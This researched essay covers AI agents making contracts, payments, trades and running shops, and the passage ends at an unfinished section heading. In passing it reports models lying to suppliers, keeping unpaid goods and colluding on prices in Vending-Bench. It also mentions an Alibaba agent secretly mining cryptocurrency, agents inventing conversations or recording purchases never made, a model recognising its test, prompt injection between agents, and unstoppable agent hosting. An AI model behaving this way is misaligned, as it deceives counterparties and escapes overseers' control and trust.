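An AI agent could order 3,000 coats instead of 300 and leave a shop with a bill for $240,000. If the shop has bought about 300 coats from the same wholesaler every August for ten years, the wholesaler should probably have realised that something was wrong, and the shop might not be bound by the order. If the shop is a new customer and the wholesaler regularly ships 3,000 coats to others, he had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the shop has to pay.

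The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn more about AI. An owner who has read that agents sometimes add a zero could reasonably expect that hers might. A court would have to decide whether she needed to be able to foresee this particular mistake or only mistakes in general. The guide suggests the former, because its test is what the user could have expected of the particular action in the circumstances.

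### The Air Canada chatbot

Air Canada appeared to argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. While he was looking at fares, a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this.

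Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone relies on (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

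The ruling is limited evidence about contracts, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for careless information, not for a contract the chatbot had made. A small claims decision in one Canadian province also doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Still, it is hard to see how another court could accept Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Moffatt would then have had a claim only against a chatbot with no money, and the airline could have let it promise anything without being liable.

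### How good are AI negotiators?

The legal rules are the same however well an AI negotiates, so evidence of its skill has to come from the bargaining itself. Companies have used AI for real negotiations for several years. Pactum, a negotiation software company, supplied Walmart with a chatbot that bargains with suppliers by text, within limits that Walmart sets. A 2022 Harvard Business Review article co-written by Walmart managers reported that, in a Canadian pilot, the chatbot reached agreements with 64 percent of suppliers, against a target of 20 percent, and saved Walmart 1.5 percent on average.

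Walmart's chatbot negotiated mostly with suppliers that the company's buyers had little time for. Its results are therefore fairly compared with no negotiation at all, and a cheap chatbot can improve on that without being as good as a human buyer. It also worked from a narrow list of possible trades, such as a lower price in return for better terms elsewhere in the contract. This ability is useful, but it is a long way from general intelligence.

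Michelle Vaccaro of MIT and colleagues tested more open-ended bargaining in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). People in an international contest wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Agents with a warm manner did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of the gains. Some tactics had no close human equivalent, such as prompt injection, in which one agent hides instructions in its messages to manipulate the other.

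A person hiring a negotiator wants one who isn't too eager to agree. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling and point out that AI makes it much easier to apply, since a user can in principle choose her agent's preferences. If both sides choose agents that are reluctant to agree, they may lose deals that would have benefited both.

Suppose each coat costs the wholesaler $60 and is worth $100 to the shop, so there is $40 per coat to divide. If the shop owner's agent will never pay more than $70 and the wholesaler's agent is flexible, the shop owner gets at least $30 of the $40. If the wholesaler responds with an agent that will never accept less than $90, there is no deal, and together they lose $12,000 on 300 coats. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible "race to the bottom". A failed negotiation doesn't necessarily show a lack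 of skill, because both agents may be doing exactly what their users asked.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and how they wanted their Claude agent to bargain. The agents then spent a week posting listings and haggling in the company's chat software. They did not consult the employees while bargaining or ask them to approve deals.

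The agents listed more than 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. One man's agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. A woman had let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office "on behalf of Claude", though legally they must belong to the woman or the company.

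Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research, with the same people and items but no real exchange of goods. The agents in the real market and one of the copies all used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two copies, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random and the same items appeared in several markets, it could separate the effect of the model from the effect of having better items to sell.

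| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Average price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Average price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars was a sizeable share of a typical deal. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus.

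Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that favorable to Opus would occur by chance about one time in six. The shop owner could likewise lose a few dollars on every coat for years without knowing, unless she could see what a better agent would have paid.

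An agent's bargaining style mattered much less than its model. Employees told their agents to be friendly, to drive a hard bargain or, in one case, to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. Employees who gave aggressive instructions got no statistically significant difference in prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices those employees had set. This seems to conflict with the MIT-led contest, where an agent's manner was linked to its results. But the contestants were trying to win and could refine their instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees gave theirs in a short interview. A market of 69 people might also be too small to show a modest effect.

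Project Deal is good evidence that AI agents can negotiate simple sales from start to finish. But the participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade with colleagues, and they had little to lose and little reason to cheat. Anthropic warned that agents dealing with companies might face manipulation that its employees had no reason to try.

Its claim that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is too strong. California, where the deals happened, has had rules on electronic agents for decades, so a court would have had a fairly clear starting point if an employee had refused to hand over a snowboard. The rules are far less developed on an agent's duty to its user and on whether a company must disclose that its agent is much stronger than the other party's.

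### Two agents and a logo

On 18 June 2026 ClawBank, the company behind the agent Manfred, and a start-up called Shodai announced that two AI agents had signed a Ricardian contract for a logo. This type of contract, which the cryptographer Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, links legal text to data a program can act on. According to Unchained, the companies said that the agents had negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance conditions, and had then signed through an ordinary e-signature service. The signed document pointed to a blockchain program that would track the one milestone and release payment when it was met.

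*AI Agents Execute Contract Without Human Involvement* (Miller, 2026) described a contract between two companies' AI agents as the first Ricardian contract without any human signatures. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* went further and wrongly claimed that agents could not sign contracts at all until May 2026. Both companies are in Ohio, which, like other states, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, so a contract between their electronic agents needed no human signature. The Act requires a "person" to adopt an electronic signature, but a company counts as a person, and each agent was signing for a company.

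If the logo never arrived, the buyer's company would sue the seller's company, because the companies are the parties to the contract, just as they would be if two human employees had signed. A judge could order the seller's company to return the money or pay damages, but the buyer's company could collect only from the seller's company's assets. The reports don't give the logo's price, the companies' assets or the owners' names. If one person owns both companies, that person would be on both sides of the lawsuit.

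The second article raises harder questions about evidence, including whose testimony a court would accept and whether the counterparty has changed if somebody upgrades the model between the negotiation and the work. The upgrade should not matter much to the contract, just as a company that replaces its shop manager after ordering coats still has to pay for them.

Testimony is a bigger problem. A lawyer can question a human manager under oath about what she took "winter weight" to mean when she ordered the coats. An AI agent can't take an oath, and if someone asks it months later why it agreed to a term, it may invent a plausible reason. The court would probably rely on messages and logs from the time, so it would matter a great deal who kept them and whether anyone could have altered them.

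The payment program avoids some lawsuits, but only if whoever accepts the work judges it well. If the buyer's agent accepts a logo that closely copies another company's trademark, the seller gets paid, and the trademark owner, who is not a party to the contract, can sue the buyer's company for using the logo.

The deal is weak evidence of an agreement between AI "counterparties", as the companies called it, because both agents came from ClawBank, and its founder had set them the goal of making a deal. A deal with an unrelated company that had its own lawyer and money at risk would have been a much better test.

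### An AI with something to lose

Software was forming binding contracts without human review before modern AI, by the 1990s at the latest, for example in a car maker's ordering system. If that is the milestone, it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence for AGI.

If the milestone is for an AI to negotiate a deal in ordinary language and close it without asking anyone, AI has already met it, at least for small sales. Project Deal met it in 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which later completed only about 4 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. So a system can competently negotiate over a used bike while failing at most paid remote work. Negotiating over a factory or a merger would require much more, but a system that could do so might still not be a party to the contract.

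No AI has yet been a party to a contract itself, with something to lose by breaking it. The law does not yet allow this because an AI agent is not a legal person, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* notes. Even under Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies, the company would be the party to the contract, not the AI managing it.

Andrew D'Souza argues in *Principals* (2026), an essay on the site of the AI company Boardy, that AI has produced billions of agents and no principals, because someone else always bears the consequences of an AI's mistakes. He thinks the next step is for AI to become a principal. He says people trust an agent, however capable, only as far as they trust whoever stands behind it, and that "ability has nothing to do with" being a principal. Boardy has an obvious interest in AI taking on that role, but D'Souza is right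 to separate the role from ability, since an associate at an investment firm may be smarter than every partner and still lack the authority to invest the firm's money.

Some engineers are trying to build responsibility into the agreements themselves. Sharma (2026) argues in *PACT*, a draft technical standard by one independent author, that existing systems let agents prove their identity, record their work and move money, but don't make one party financially liable to another for undelivered work. Sharma's format would require the parties to sign a statement of liability as part of every contract, and would extend it to subcontractors. This would make it clearer who pays, but it wouldn't make the AI pay, since the party named could be its operator.

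The law could change this by letting an AI own money and owe debts. Even then, a court judgment would matter to the AI only if it needed the money for something. Lending to an agent that loses little by defaulting raises the same problem. A convincing case would be an AI that earned its own funds, broke a contract, lost in court and paid all the damages from those funds. The judgment would show that the law treated the AI as a party. Evidence of its ability would have to come from elsewhere, such as how it had earned the money and whether suppliers who knew about the lawsuit would sign with it again.

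## Do AI systems already take part in markets on their own?

Programs have traded on financial markets for decades without a human approving each order, and AI agents now make small online purchases the same way. But the money has nearly always belonged to a person or a company, which has also borne the losses. Nobody has yet shown an AI trading with money of its own that it can lose for good.

### Trading by fixed rules

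In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to buy and sell and at what price. A simple one might buy a share whenever it is a cent cheaper on one exchange than on another, then sell it on the other a moment later. A person writes the rule, and the program applies it thousands of times a day. Such programs place a large share of the orders on the main stock markets.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats this as the first of three generations of financial AI. Systems that learn patterns from data came next, followed by agents that can handle a whole task, from research to trade. Automated traders changed how prices move during the day long before language models appeared, without understanding what any of the companies do.

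Software needs little intelligence to trade on its own. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, was running new software on its order servers, but a technician had failed to install it on one of the eight. When the market opened, a long-disused function on that server started up and kept sending orders without recording that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes it made some 4 million trades and left Knight with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions. Getting rid of them cost about $440 million, and outside investors had to rescue the company within days.

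No human approved the trades, and the exchanges cancelled only a few of them. Knight had to honour the rest, much as a new customer who orders 3,000 coats by mistake has to pay for them if the wholesaler had no reason to suspect an error. The software made the decisions, but Knight put up the money, owed the obligations and bore the losses. If trading without human approval were a sign of AGI, this program would have qualified, even though it couldn't tell when it had finished its job.

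Financial firms mostly use newer AI under supervision. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 75 percent of British financial firms already used AI. The AI made at least some decisions automatically in 55 percent of the reported uses, but only a small share of uses were fully autonomous.

### How an agent pays by card

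Card networks want to let agents buy things without losing track of what the customer asked for. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes one way to do this. Suppose the coat shop's owner wants an agent to buy wooden hangers for no more than $150. She first registers her card with the agent and verifies her identity. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that only this agent can use. She also sets up a passkey, which lets her approve things on her own device, for example with a fingerprint.

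When she asks for the hangers, she confirms the request with the passkey. The agent then sends Visa a mandate that describes the purchase and sets a spending limit and an expiry time. The agent shows her some hangers, and she picks one and chooses a card. The agent can fetch the payment credentials only after she has made these choices, and Visa issues them for one amount and one merchant. The agent pays the merchant and reports the result. Visa plans to check that the credentials match her instructions and that the merchant's charge matches the credentials.

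The owner is the one making the purchase, even though the agent does the searching and checkout. Recurring instructions might give an agent more discretion, and a sample request in Visa's guide repeats weekly with a limit of $10,000. Even then, there is a company behind the agent, because Visa requires the agent's provider to register with a legal name and a business identifier.

Liability is less clear. The guide says that using a passkey can make a payment eligible for a "liability shift", which usually means that the card's issuing bank, rather than the merchant, bears the loss if the cardholder turns out not to have made the purchase. The shift doesn't settle who pays when the real cardholder's agent buys coat racks instead of hangers. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that it could be the customer, the platform running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant.

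Mastercard and Google are working on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. If an agent buys racks instead of hangers, the record should make it easier to show what the owner asked for, but someone would still have to decide who pays for the racks.

### How software pays with x402

Cards work for buying shoes and flights, but their fixed fees make them impractical for a payment of half a cent. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare launched the x402 protocol in May 2025 for payments of that size. The protocol's name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used.

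If the shop's agent wants a weather forecast from a paid service, it sends a request, and the server replies with code 402 and a price, perhaps one cent. The agent signs an authorisation for one cent with its wallet's secret key and sends the request again. A facilitator, a company that processes these payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network's fee. The server then sends the forecast. The payment is nearly always in USDC, the digital dollar that Bank of Bots used to pay out its loan.

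The x402 protocol includes no mandate and doesn't require a human to approve the purchase. The payer can spend everything in the wallet unless the owner has set a lower limit. The only credential is a signature, which a script can produce as easily as an AI. According to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), x402 was not designed to establish who is responsible for a payment. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but most don't.

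Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a blockchain transfer is generally final, while a bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong person. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

### How much of the traffic is agents?

Outsiders can count x402 payments because they are recorded on public blockchains, but they can't count agents' card payments this way. The x402 counts are very large, but much of the traffic is people or companies paying themselves.

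Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. The researchers traced where each payer's money had come from and where the recipient sent it next. In 21 percent of the payments, a wallet provably paid itself or a closed group of wallets passed the same money around. Nearly all the self-payments came from three wallets in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds.

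Another 64 percent of payments were between wallets in the same linked group. In one such group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 percent of the money to the funder. Ling and colleagues don't call these payments fake, because a company managing wallets for many customers could produce a similar pattern. But payments within one group aren't evidence that independent agents are buying from independent sellers.

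Faking traffic is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees. Genuine traffic is also hard to recognise, since real agents make frequent, tiny, identical payments too. Ling and colleagues could therefore only estimate that genuine payments totalled between $188,000, the amount that reached a service they could identify from a public catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount that was not provably circular.

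Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts on three blockchains. He started with $52.7 million in payments since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A stricter test also required payers to continue this pattern for months, and either to appear in a public agent registry or to pay more than one seller. Payers who passed accounted for between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million.

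These tests could mistake an agent that buys the same one-cent forecast every hour for a script, as Hodge acknowledges. They could also count a script as an agent if it buys several things at varying prices.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger figure, which covers August. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted every payment that used the same kind of signed authorisation, whether or not it involved agents. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88 percent of the money.

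| Count | Period | All payments | What remains after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, one blockchain | $44.1 million | $0.2 million to $20.3 million of independent trade |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million that looks like agents |
| Bitquery | August 2026, five blockchains | $2.59 billion | $317 million without the one contract, most of it still not agents |

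Two repeating patterns made up 83 percent of the tiny payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. In one, a single wallet had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. In the other, a few hundred wallets made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen recipients. The remaining payments come to about 2.2 million a month. The median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August, and fewer than 6 percent of July's sellers earned anything that month. There is a small core of real business, though, since about three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still trading in August.

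Software already buys things without anyone approving each purchase. Hodge estimates that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through the x402 payment protocol. But payment records can't show whether an AI chose a purchase, so a rising number of payments is almost no evidence for AGI.

### Language models trading real money

Trading contests at least make clear which AI is deciding. In October 2025 the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, contracts that let a trader bet several times the money deposited. Each model received the same market data and instructions, and no human approved its trades. After a little over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model about 5 percent. The other four had lost money, including GPT-5, which lost the most at more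 than 60 percent.

Luck could easily have produced Qwen's 22 percent gain. Suppose that none of the six models has any skill, and that borrowing makes each account's value move by about 8 percent on a typical day. The typical swing grows with the square root of time, so over 17 days it would be 8 × √17, or about 33 percent. An account would then gain 22 percent or more by chance about one time in four. If the six accounts were independent, the chance that at least one of them gained that much would be 1 − 0.75^6, or about 82 percent.

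The accounts weren't independent, because the models were trading the same few cryptocurrencies. That makes the contest's results harder to interpret, since a model that simply bet on rising prices would look skilled over two weeks when prices rose.

Nof1 then ran a second round with American stocks, in which eight models each traded under four sets of rules. This design was better because a model that wins under only one set of rules was probably lucky. But this round also lasted only about two weeks, and all 32 accounts faced the same market. An experimental version of xAI's Grok did best, whereas an earlier Grok had lost nearly half its money in the first round.

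Testing a model on old prices would provide years of data in an afternoon, but the model may have read about those years in training. A system that knows Nvidia's shares soared in 2024 doesn't need skill to buy them in a simulation of 2023. Live tests avoid this problem. One that Gong mentions, *When Agents Trade*, covers both stocks and cryptocurrencies, so its results depend less on conditions in any one market.

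Live trading tests take years to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose an excellent trader beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a typical swing of 20 points around that average. Her average lead would take (2 × 20 / 10)², or 16, years to reach twice its statistical uncertainty, the usual minimum for ruling out luck. A model that beat the market by 20 points with the same swings would still need four years, and its developer would probably have retired it by then.

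Running extra copies of the model helps less in a trading test than in a test of whether an agent repays loans, because the copies would tend to make the same trades on the same day. Testers would learn more by starting accounts on many different dates, in markets that don't move together, and comparing each account with a simple rule such as buying everything and holding it.

Even a long and well-designed contest would only measure trading skill. Nof1 supplied the money and bore the losses, so GPT-5 owed nothing after losing more than $6,000.

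### Definitions that leave out the owner

Researchers have tried to define what makes a financial agent autonomous. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI agents that handle money, use a definition with four parts. The software runs on one or more language models and

1. keeps lasting control of financial assets or means of payment,
2. plans and carries out transactions independently,
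3. doesn't need human approval for each transaction, and
4. deals with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks or other agents.

This excludes tools that wait for a human to confirm, chatbots that only give advice, and trading programs that follow fixed rules, such as the one on Knight's runaway server. A model in Alpha Arena would qualify. A shopping agent with standing permission to use someone's card might too, because the first part includes other people's payment credentials.

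Mao and colleagues also grade autonomy by how closely a human supervises, from level 0, where the AI only advises, to level 3, where humans set general goals and limits and the agent does everything else. The coat shop's manager, choosing stock within head office's limits, would be at about level 2. If head office stopped reviewing her orders and just told her to make a profit, she would move to level 3, although the company would still own the coats and bear every loss.

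Gong defines agent-to-agent finance by an agent's ability to start or shape a transaction under delegated authority. The definition covers software agents that find trading partners, exchange services, transfer value and leave verifiable records. It would include some simple scripts that control a wallet, but Mao and colleagues would exclude those scripts because they don't use a language model.

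Of the four questions, Mao and colleagues' definition covers only who decides, not whose money the agent uses, whom its transactions bind, or who bears the loss. Gong goes further on the law, assuming that a human or an institution remains the principal, but treats the division of liability as unsettled. Leaving these questions open is reasonable for researchers studying security or payment systems, since a stolen wallet is a problem whoever owns it. But a report that an "autonomous financial agent" has made a million dollars might describe a tool that made the money for its owner.

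### An AI that could go broke

The strongest version of this milestone is an AI that trades its own capital, keeps the profits, bears the losses, and goes broke if it loses too much. It would have to pay for its computing out of its earnings, and nobody could withdraw its capital or replace what it lost. No known system clearly meets these conditions. Software can't legally own capital, so the nearest candidates are agents that control crypto wallets.

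The most famous example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set up to post on social media. After it received a $50,000 gift in Bitcoin, somebody else launched a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, inspired by its posts. The bot's wallet received some of the coins, and the bot promoted them. According to Marino and Juels, the holding rose to more than $1 million.

This was closer to advertising than to trading. A celebrity who receives free shares in a drinks company and then praises the drink may get rich without knowing anything about drinks or shares. Ayrey also reportedly reviewed the bot's posts and controlled its wallet. When the price later fell by more than 90 percent, people who had bought near the top lost savings, but Truth Terminal had paid nothing for its coins and could keep posting for as long as Ayrey ran it.

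Other agents, including Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt, have lost real money. An attacker tricked AIxbt into sending away $100,000 in cryptocurrency. These losses couldn't be reversed, but they aren't evidence of an agent facing ruin, because a human could refill the wallet.

Marino and Juels describe a different kind of near miss at Alibaba, where researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Even the idea of making money came from the software, but the agent was using Alibaba's computers and electricity, so the company would have paid for any failure.

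It may be technically possible to make an AI agent truly independent. Marino and Juels report that developers can already run agents on networks of hardware designed to stop the machines' owners from reading or changing what runs inside. If only the agent held the key to its wallet, its creator could add money but not withdraw it. The creator might also be unable to stop the agent, and people it defrauded might have nobody to sue. Most lawmakers would probably want to prevent this, however clever the agent was.

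Survival would not necessarily show much ability either, because it depends heavily on starting capital. Suppose an agent's computing costs $20 a day, or $7,300 a year. With $10,000, it could sit idle for 500 days, but to last indefinitely it would have to earn 73 percent a year, which almost no human investor manages. With $1 million, it could buy government bonds paying 4 percent and earn more than five times its costs without making another trade.

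## Can an AI run a business at a profit?

AI agents make money in a simulated vending business and seem to do well with snack machines in offices, but the real shop and café they manage are losing money. No AI-run business seems to have published accounts showing a profit after rent, wages and the cost of the AI. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a small start-up founded in 2023. *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, gives its goal as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

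### A simulated vending machine

In his conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) recalls that few benchmarks in 2024 tested whether an AI could keep making sensible decisions over a long period. He and Backlund built one in which a language model manages a simulated vending machine. In the first version, every model had some runs that went badly wrong. The Decoder reported that in these runs the model typically treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, then got stuck in a loop or gave up.

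The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine, and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries come late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

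Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports what the models cost to run. The last column subtracts that cost and the original $500.

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of the AI for a year | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

These results are better than those of the early runs but well below what a skilled person might earn. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times as much as Astra.

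Some of the models' money came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda but told another it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. In a version where several agents compete on the same street, models tried to fix prices, which is a crime for American companies. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A real supplier might sue or warn other suppliers, so tricks that make money in a simulation may lose money in real life. Cheating isn't necessary for a high score, though, since Andon Labs found that Astra never lied.

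In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that the model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. Fable suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include such problems. But it also haggled weakly and ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices. Suspicion may not fully explain the result, since Fable 5.1 had also done poorly, with $5,422. Still, a model may run a shop differently if it thinks its customers are fake, which makes the score harder to interpret.

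### Project Vend

In Project Vend, in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It sold snacks from a fridge and some baskets. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, while people did the physical work.

The first phase lasted about a month and lost money. By Anthropic's account, the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It stocked up on tungsten cubes after one customer asked for one, then sold them for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. News Anyway reports that Claudius also invented conversations with staff, and at one point became convinced it was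 human and tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

In the second phase, later that year, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including records of its customers and of item costs. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as manager, according to IntuitionLabs' overview of the project. Anthropic reported that discounts fell by about 80 percent, but that Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting, seems to have helped more. Loss-making weeks became rare. The agents still nearly agreed to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, but an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

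Anthropic and Andon Labs later put a vending machine run by an AI agent, Claudius, in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic's employees had also teased Claudius, but the journalists did it more deliberately.

Later agents were harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. The agent refused a request backed by a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead. But when dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the conference.

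Petersson told Fortune that the office vending machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. This may be true, since a vending machine in an office has regular customers and probably little or no rent. But Andon Labs has given more detail about sales than about profits. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted $14,000 in total sales, "not profits", from seven machines, and said that the company's staff helped with restocking and ordering for a fee. Whether the machines make money depends a lot on whether that fee covers the cost of the staff's time.

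### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's affluent Cow Hollow neighborhood, and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. It hired painters through Yelp, advertised jobs, and interviewed about 20 people with its camera off. It chose to sell candles, books, games and art prints.

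Luna said it could turn a profit in three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely, but they planned to switch to better models as they came out and believed a profit was eventually possible. Luna made some basic mistakes early on, such as ordering 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listing them as merchandise. It also failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* put the losses in the first few weeks at $13,000.

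After about five months, the budget was down to $61,186, according to a TIME figure cited by LobsterBlog. The German retail site etailment reported about $20,000 in revenue and about the same in AI costs, which Andon Labs has to pay to Anthropic. In one example it gave, Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

The reports don't specify whether the budget covered rent and wages, but it almost certainly didn't cover both in full. If the shop's revenue went back into the budget, Luna spent about $59,000 in five months. Rent for those months was $37,500, at $7,500 a month. Luna had also hired two full-time workers, who would cost at least $33,000 at San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour. Rent and wages would then total more than $70,000, before any spending on stock.

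It probably covered neither. Felix Johnson, who leads the shop's staff, said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* that the backers would pay for rent and operations for three years so that the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit. If so, the loss was much larger than the $39,000 missing from the budget.

| Cost over about five months | Amount |
|---|---|
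| Fall in Luna's budget | $39,000 |
| Rent | $37,500 |
| Wages for two workers, at least | $33,000 |
| AI | $20,000 |
| **Loss if the budget covered no rent, wages or AI** | **about $130,000** |

*The wages are an estimate. If the budget did pay the rent, the loss would be about $92,000.*

Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg article. Sales of $20,000 over five months are about $130 a day, so the shop would have missed this target even if its goods had cost nothing.

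### How Luna fired someone

Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy in the spring and then lost track of it. LobsterBlog counted 27 times when employees said they would be late and Luna told them not to worry. In July, a worker opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged the delay as no issue.

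Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to LobsterBlog, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a human manager pressed it. Staff at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision. Calling this the first time an AI fired a human is generous, since a human raised the subject and pushed for the outcome. Luna was also hasty in replacing the worker, recommending a candidate who had missed their first interview (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

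People also sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift. Citing Der Spiegel, etailment reports that Andon Labs intervened several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the late worker much sooner. He has also said that more ruthless models made more money in tests, so a more profitable Luna might not be a better boss.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

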